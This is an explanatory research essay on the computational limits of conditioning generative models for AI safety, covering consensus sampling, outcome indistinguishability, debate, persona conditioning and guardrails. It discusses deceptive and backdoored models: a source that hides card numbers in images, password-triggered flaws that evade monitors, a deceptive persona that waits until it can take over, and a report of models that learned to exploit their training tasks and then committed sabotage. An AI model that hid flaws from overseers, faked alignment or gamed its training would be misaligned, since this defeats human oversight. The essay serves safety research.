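The risk bound follows in two steps. The chance that a given round draws y and returns it is exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities of y. This can't exceed the average over any s of the models, including the s safest. Adding over all unsafe outputs and all R rounds gives

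risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

If two of three models each have a risk of 10^−9 and R = 10, the risk is at most 10^−8, whatever the third model does. The bound holds for every set of outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe".

The algorithm is fast because each round takes only one draw and k probability calculations. Ten rounds with three models take at most 10 draws and 30 calculations. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no method can decline less often without a larger worst-case risk factor. A malicious model can pass at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information through a reply, or two bits at R = 3, because its influence amounts to choosing which of R draws from the safe models to return, or returning none.

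The algorithm's main weakness is how often it declines to answer. The overlap of a group of models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability any of them assigns to that output. If two of three models are safe and those two have an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm declines with probability at most 0.9^R, or about 35% at R = 10. In general, this guarantee requires a majority of the models to be safe.

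Overlap can shrink quickly as outputs get longer. If one source produces fair random bits and another produces 1 with probability 0.52, their overlap is about 87% for 64 bits, 5% for 10,000 bits and less than one in a billion for 100,000. Independently trained language models can differ much more than this, and Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which even harmless models had very little overlap. The method works better for short answers, such as yes or no.

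One of their proposals for increasing overlap is to aim every model at the same target, such as a small trusted model conditioned on writing a valid proof. The small model would seldom write one unaided, as they note, so the proposal brings back the problem of conditioning on a rare event.

One test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a 20-digit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none, although with only 30 prompts the true rate could be as high as 12%.

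| Maximum rounds R | Share of prompts declined | Share the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% |

The predictions follow from the setup. The two honest sources were the same model, so they gave an ordinary image the same probability p, while the third source gave it practically zero. The two smallest values average p/2, so each round succeeds half the time. The experiment therefore confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how much different models overlap.

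The assumption that s models are safe has to hold on each prompt. It is plausible for a backdoor that someone planted in one model, but less so for jailbreaks, since the same jailbreak can work on many models. The algorithm also needs the exact probability of each reply, which is hard to compute for models that reason privately before answering.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that declines less often. After R failed rounds, it flips a coin, and on heads it returns one of the rejected candidates with the highest agreement scores. This must increase the worst-case risk factor, by Kalai and colleagues' optimality theorem. If no two models' outputs overlap, every candidate is an output only one model would have produced, and that model may be the malicious one.

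### Approximations that no fast observer can detect

Some proposals for overseeing AI need a probability instead of a sample. In Bayesian oversight, a system would estimate how likely a claim is to be true, or an action to be harmful, given all the evidence. This conditional probability is called the posterior, and computing it exactly is #P-hard in general. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* therefore suggests requiring only that the system's outputs be outcome-indistinguishable from the true posterior.

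Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, define the idea for yes-or-no outcomes. A predictor gives each case i a probability. An observer A sees a case with either its real outcome o or an outcome õ drawn at random using the predictor's probability. The predictor is outcome-indistinguishable if, for every observer in a chosen class,

| P(A accepts (i, o)) − P(A accepts (i, õ)) | ≤ ε.

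Producing outcomes that no fast observer can tell from real ones can be much easier than computing the posterior. For example, cryptographers can turn any one-way function into another, f, whose input s has a yes-or-no property that no fast algorithm can guess from f(s) noticeably better than chance. If f is one-to-one, f(s) determines s, so the true posterior for the property is always 0 or 1. A predictor that always answers 1/2 is then off by 1/2 every time, yet no fast observer can tell outcomes drawn from its predictions from real ones.

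A general way to build such a predictor is to start with any guess, find an observer that can tell its predictions from the truth, adjust the predictions in the direction that observer reveals, and repeat. Each adjustment brings the predictions closer to the truth, so the process ends after on the order of 1/ε² steps. The predictor's size depends on what the observers may examine. In the table, t is the size of an observer and d is the length of a case's description.

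| What the observer may examine | Size of predictor that is enough |
|---|---|
| Cases and outcomes | order t/ε² |
| Also the predictions for those cases | order t/ε² |
| Also the predictions for m other cases of its choice | t · m^O(1/ε²) |
| The predictor's code (for observers of polynomial size) | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

The first two levels are tractable however complicated the world is. Dwork and colleagues prove that the upper two are not tractable in general, assuming that counting groups of k mutual friends in a network of n people takes time n^Ω(k). A separate hardness proof assumes only that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can't solve every problem solvable with polynomial memory.

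*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to debate, in which two AI systems argue so that a human can judge a hard question. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover then has to find a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The estimator doesn't need the true probabilities, only ones that the prover can't distinguish from them, and producing those doesn't take much more computation than the prover uses.

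The estimator can give low probabilities to subclaims that are too hard for anyone to check, which protects against a prover that hides a flaw in them. Correct arguments can also fail if small changes in the probabilities of their subclaims would overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because rejecting a sound argument is safer than accepting a false one. UK AISI notes that the proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm, which it suspects is unavoidable.

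Outcome indistinguishability gives weak protection against rare harms because its error, ε, is additive. To distinguish a risk of one in a million from zero, ε has to be below 10^−6, which makes the predictor about 10^12 times as large as the observers it has to satisfy.

Outcome indistinguishability also doesn't protect against harms that observers can't detect. Suppose 1% of the programs an AI writes contain a flaw that only a secret password triggers, and no fast observer can tell these programs from the others. A predictor that gives every program a 1% chance of being flawed is then outcome-indistinguishable from the truth. An overseer that blocks only programs with a predicted risk above 5% would let every flawed program through. Consensus sampling could block them if enough independent models are unlikely to write the same flaw, because it can reject a flawed program without detecting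 the flaw.

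## What do the limits mean for alignment proposals built on conditioning?

Several proposals for safe AI describe the intended system as a conditioned model, and which hardness results apply depends on the condition. The condition can be text, such as an opening statement that a careful expert wrote the document. It can be a hidden cause of the text, such as the author actually being a careful expert. Or it can be an outcome, such as the plan in the document being safe to carry out.

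### Text, cause and outcome

The blog post *Conditioning Generative Models* gives an example of how the same text can have very different causes. Its prompt begins "I am Alice, the world's best alignment researcher", and the model then writes Alice's answers to an interviewer. Even if the answers are excellent, at least three characters could have given them: an aligned Alice, a deceptive Alice who is pretending to be aligned until she can take over, and an overconfident Alice who happened to do well.

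Let C be the prompt and z the hidden cause, here the kind of Alice. The model's continuations are a mixture over the possible causes:

p(x | C) = Σ_z p(z | C) · p(x | z, C).

*R²A* (2026) divides a language model's behaviour in the same way, into selecting a persona and acting it out. Conditioning on a cause z means keeping only one term of the sum. A prompt can't do this because z is not part of any text. The prompt can only change the weights p(z | C).

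Suppose the weights are 90% for the aligned Alice, 9% for the overconfident one and 1% for the deceptive one. The developer adds to the prompt that Alice has proved 132 theorems, as the post suggests. If that would be true of half the aligned and deceptive Alices but only one in 1,000 overconfident ones, Bayes' rule reduces the overconfident Alice's weight to 0.02%. The deceptive Alice's weight rises slightly, to 1.1%, because she is as good at mathematics as the aligned one. Perfect inference would give the same weights, so this limit comes from the evidence, not computation. The post also describes an Alice who defects only when a hash of the day's date ends in 23a5b1, which happens about once in 16.8 million days. Ordinary transcripts would almost never distinguish her from the aligned Alice.

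Text can also be a poor guide to outcomes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) reports an example with GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When the same title was presented as that of a technical report from a research organisation, the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The new prompt made the text more likely to claim a solution, whereas conditioning on the report actually containing one would be event conditioning.

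### A prompt of good conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) built an early assistant by giving models with up to 52 billion parameters a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen sample conversations. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. The prompt reduced toxicity, and when the models were continuing toxic text, the reduction was greatest in the largest models. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. The models seem to have inferred a type of character from the examples and predicted what that character would do in other situations.

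Applying the prompt takes no more computation than reading it, so the theorems about event conditioning don't apply. But the effect depends on how well the network has learned to infer from prompts. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on the same tasks with and without a persona in the prompt. The personas made the content more expert, but they also lowered strict instruction-following accuracy by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model and increased unsupported details about the real world.

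Askell and colleagues also trained a model to behave as if the prompt were always there, which they call context distillation. The training minimises

KL( p_0(· | C) ‖ p_θ ),

where p_0 is the original model and p_θ the new one. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would teach the model something different. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on that list doesn't begin with 64, although it soon picks up the counting pattern.

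Context distillation is an easy case of amortisation. The prompted model supplies the correct next-token probabilities for any training text, so there is no need to estimate V or wait for rare successes. Human raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time.

Prompting takes little computation, but the amount it takes doesn't indicate how risky the prompt is. With rejection sampling, by contrast, the factor 1/Z that bounds the added risk is also the average number of draws. For a prompt, Z is the probability that the base model would write the prompt itself. If the prompt has 6,000 tokens with a typical probability of one in ten, Z is 10^−6,000, and the bound guarantees nothing. Most of that improbability comes from incidental wording that has no bearing on safety. Still, a dangerous prompt takes no more computation than a harmless one.

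Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to produce fully aligned behaviour. They worried, among other things, that the model would imitate an honest-seeming assistant from its training data instead of being honest about its own abilities. For example, it might imply that it can book a flight.

### Predicting a world in which the work gets done

Hubinger and colleagues want to use predictive models for harder tasks, such as alignment research. The developer would supply observations that imply a safe and productive world, and the model would predict what people in that world write. Hubinger and colleagues compare a model's training data to the output of cameras. The developer can condition on what a camera shows but not on the facts behind it. A camera could show a diamond in a vault even if a thief has taken the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera.

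The main worry in these proposals is that a request may be too ambitious. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by people, but by 2022 the players were most likely computers. Similarly, a model conditioned on a brilliant solution to alignment may predict that its author is an AI, possibly one that wants to manipulate the reader.

Suppose the model gives probability q to the existence of a malign superintelligence that could produce whatever the developer conditions on, and probability e to people producing it. When both numbers are small, the probability that the malign AI is the author is about

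q / (q + e).

If q is one in a million, this is 0.1% when e is one in 1,000, but 99.9% when e is one in a billion. In this case the danger is as large as the bound p(B)/Z allows, because Z is about q + e. Exact conditioning wouldn't help, because the exact conditional distribution contains the danger.

Asking for less, or dividing the work into separate requests, reduces the risk that the model predicts a deceptive AI. If each of three pieces of research has a probability of one in 1,000, requesting them separately keeps the risk near 0.1% per request. Putting two finished pieces into a prompt and asking for the third lowers the probability of the whole to about one in a billion, which raises the risk. Risk still accumulates across separate requests, so if each has an independent 0.1% chance of predicting a deceptive AI, 1,000 requests would produce about one such prediction on average.

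Computational limits also affect other parts of the proposal. *Conditioning Generative Models* suggests a prompt in which Alice has machine-checkable proofs for 47 open problems and an interviewer asks to see some. The prompt is easy to write, but continuing it correctly requires finding the proofs, just as continuing "The prime factors of N are" requires factoring N. The post assumes that the model stays accurate whatever we condition it on, and acknowledges relying heavily on this assumption. If one-way functions exist, no efficient autoregressive model can satisfy it for every prompt.

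Writing the observations can be hard too. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model may recognise an invented observation as a prompt, because some things are easier to check than to produce. Their example is the factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number published as a factoring challenge. A genuine news report from the future might contain those factors, but a developer can't write that report without finding them.

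Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a developer could avoid inconsistencies in an invented picture of a dog by conditioning on a second AI judging that the observation contains a dog. The theorems would apply directly, because this is event conditioning, and the sampler would need V or many attempts. Hubinger and colleagues also count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as conditioning, and it has the same difficulty when good outputs are rare.

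### Training as evidence about a character

According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. A stronger version treats fine-tuning itself as conditioning. If training uses replies y_k to inputs x_k, the weight of character z becomes proportional to

p(z) · Π_k p(y_k | x_k, z).

Suppose one character in 1,000 is malicious and inserts security flaws into half the code it writes, while the other characters are helpful and do so 1% of the time. Each training example of insecure code multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50. Two examples raise its weight from 0.1% to 71%, and three raise it to 99%. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, all the characters write it, and the malicious character's weight stays at 0.1%.

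Real models behave in roughly this way. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on insecure code produced text expressing a wish to harm people, but not if the training prompts had asked for insecure code. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on text stating that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training included no examples of this behavior.

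Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controls this kind of broad misbehaviour. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters, so fine-tuning seems to use characters the model already represents.

Other evidence counts against the strong version. In one test, a user's message offered two tasks and said that a coin flip would decide between them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's text, the coin landed on the side that led to the model's preferred task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Its base model gave the two sides about equal probability in most tests. A model that only predicted the user's text should not favour the Assistant's preferred task. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, but they consider the claim that fine-tuning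 is conditioning somewhat too strong.

They are also unsure whether the character explains everything the system does. In their example, developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to switch to a persona whose knowledge ends in 2020, but only when that topic comes up. The system would then deceive its users even though no persona lies. If post-training can create such a switch, a good Assistant character isn't enough to make the system safe.

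Gradient descent adjusts the network without computing the weights in the formula, and the result may resemble a Bayesian update without being one. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show a persona in familiar and unfamiliar settings. Unsafe behaviour in unfamiliar settings rose more steeply with unsafe behaviour in familiar ones when training changed only early layers than when it changed deeper layers. Bayes' rule does not account for this difference, because the training examples provide the same evidence whichever layers change.

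Hidden causes can be hard to infer. Computing the probability of a cause from its effects is #P-hard in Bayesian networks, and no efficient observer can recover the seed of a pseudorandom generator from its output. These results don't show that ordinary character traits are hard to infer. A short list of characters is easy to compare if one can compute how likely each is to write a given reply, and people's writing usually contains many clues to their character.

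### Estimating whether an action is harmful

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that answers questions and has no goals of its own. One part generates theories that explain the data, and weights each theory by how well it predicts the data and by a prior that falls exponentially with the theory's length. The other part, the inference machine, estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over the theories. People could use the system as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

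The proposal tries to separate what a text says from whether it is true. If a document contains the sentence X, the system records "someone wrote X" as an observation and treats "X is true" as one possible cause, alongside others such as the author's intentions. It can then estimate the probability that X is true and the probability that an action causes harm.

The hardness theorems apply directly to the proposal by Bengio and colleagues, who state that exact inference is intractable because it requires summing over exponentially many explanations. They plan to train a neural network on examples generated from the theories, with an objective whose single best solution is the correct probability, so more computation should bring the estimates closer to the truth. This is consistent with the theorems, but under standard assumptions the computation required grows faster than any polynomial in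 the worst case.

A network that misses a whole theory can dangerously underestimate risk. Suppose two theories explain the evidence equally well, and an action causes harm with probability 40% under one and 0.1% under the other. The correct estimate is about 20%, but a network that never found the first theory would estimate 0.1%. A guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 1% chance of harm would then allow the action. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, where only visiting every point guarantees finding them all. They suggest confidence intervals and stricter thresholds to account for errors due to limited computation. These help when the network has the right theories but imprecise probabilities, but they help much less when it has missed a theory and there is no sign of the omission.

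They also note that a description of how the world works can be much simpler than the computation needed to answer questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but perfect play is infeasible. A one-way function is the extreme case, because it is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. They see this gap as an advantage, because the system needs real data only to learn the rules and can generate the rest itself.

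Bengio and colleagues also expect limited computation to favour theories that need less of it, much as chemists use approximations instead of solving the equations of quantum physics. A guardrail could therefore give too little weight to a theory whose prediction of harm takes a long calculation to work out.

The most recent version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about the training process and the rarity of such predictors. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training would reward this. The theorem explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The hardness results concern mistakes caused by limited computation,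 so they don't contradict the theorem, but they affect how much protection it offers.

Such mistakes are more dangerous when another AI is looking for them. The 2025 paper requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, but equal capability may not be enough. If the AI plants a flaw that only a secret password triggers, the guardrail may need vastly more computation to find it than the AI needed to plant it.

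### Does intractability defeat the proposals?

| Proposal | What it conditions on | What does the inference | Where the hardness results apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Text of good conversations | The network, as it reads the prompt | Prompts whose correct continuation is hard to compute |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Observations of a safe and useful world | The network, or training with a reward | The same prompts, and any test of the finished output |
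| Marks and colleagues | The Assistant's character, through training examples | Gradient descent, then the network | Inferring hidden causes in general |
| Bengio and colleagues | Evidence about whether a claim is true or an action harmful | A network trained to approximate the posterior | Directly |

These limits do not show that all four proposals must fail. Even granting their assumptions, the worst-case theorems rule out only an efficient method that works for every model and condition, but the proposals need one that handles the conditions their users care about. The cryptographic results show that typical instances are hard, but only for models and conditions that contain something like a one-way function.

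Training also gives a positive reason to expect good inference on common conditions. Suppose a network's KL divergence from the true distribution of replies averages 0.001 over all requests. For a kind of request that makes up 10% of the training data, the average divergence is at most 0.01, because divergence on the other requests can't be negative. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance on those requests then averages at most about 0.07. Nobody knows the true divergence, but training reduces it, most strongly for common requests.

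Safety may not require exact inference. A guardrail only has to judge whether each action's probability of harm is above a threshold. If its estimates are always within a factor of 2 of the truth, halving the threshold ensures that it catches every action above the original one, though it will also block more actions that are harmless. A system that can decline to answer, or that limits how much it raises any output's probability, can also protect users without reproducing the conditional distribution.

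These replies are weakest for rare conditions. If a kind of request makes up one in a million training examples, the same calculation allows an average divergence of 1,000, which is too large to rule anything out. The most ambitious proposals rely on such rare conditions. Hubinger and colleagues' prompts describe worlds that differ from ours, and the guardrail matters most for plans nobody has seen before. Training on rare cases, as in control tokens and alignment pretraining, helps only with the cases developers anticipate.

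Long tasks weaken the replies too, because KL divergence adds up over steps. At 0.001 per step, ten steps give a total of 0.01 and a distance of at most 0.07. Ten thousand steps give a total of 10, which makes the bound on the distance uninformative.

The evidence is mixed on whether developers can predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* studies five fine-tuned models and finds that, when training updates the whole network, the rate at which a persona appears in familiar settings often has a consistent relationship to its rate in unfamiliar ones, so developers may be able to predict one from the other. But *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites cases where a behaviour spread much further than anyone intended. In one case, models that learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks went on to commit sabotage.

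The argument from intractability undermines a common defence of these proposals without refuting the proposals themselves. The defence is that a system will be safe because it is the base model conditioned on something good. An efficient system can at best approximate that conditioned model, so its developers have to show that the approximation is good enough under the conditions that matter.

### Persona drift as evidence

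Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how well models stay in character. They had three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. The Assistant Axis is the direction in that activity from the average role to the default Assistant. A reply's position along it indicates how much the model is behaving like the default Assistant.

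Another AI then played the user in 100 conversations on each of four topics, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the Assistant in coding and writing but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a simulated user who was expressing suicidal thoughts.

Drift also made harmful answers more likely. Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B begin conversations in various roles and then asked it harmful questions. The further its first reply was from the Assistant, the more often its second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The kind of role also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

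This supports the concern that training fixes the Assistant's character only loosely, and that long or unusual conversations can move a model away from it. It doesn't show that computational limits are the cause. Lu and colleagues measured distance from the usual Assistant, not from the correct conditional distribution, which nobody knows for these conversations. A model that conditioned exactly might also drift away from the Assistant, because in human writing someone who has listened to a stranger's confidences for an hour seldom sounds like a consultant. The drift could also come from post-training that included too few conversations of this kind.

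The models also seem to respond mainly to what the user has just written, so the drift doesn't look much like small errors accumulating. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. However, the latest message itself depends on the earlier conversation.

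Lu and colleagues could also reduce the harm very cheaply. If h is the network's internal state at some layer, v the direction of the axis and τ a threshold, they replaced h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis. This leaves the state alone if its position is above the threshold and otherwise moves it up to the threshold. Applied at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80, the change reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

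An addition this small to the computation can't solve a hard inference problem, so in the cases it fixed, the model could evidently give a harmless reply without solving one. But holding the model near the Assistant also changes the target by overriding whatever the conversation implies about who is speaking, so the experiment can't show whether the network's original inference was wrong. The three models were much weaker than frontier models and either had no training in extended reasoning or, in Qwen's case, had it switched off. Stronger systems may therefore drift less or drift in different situations.
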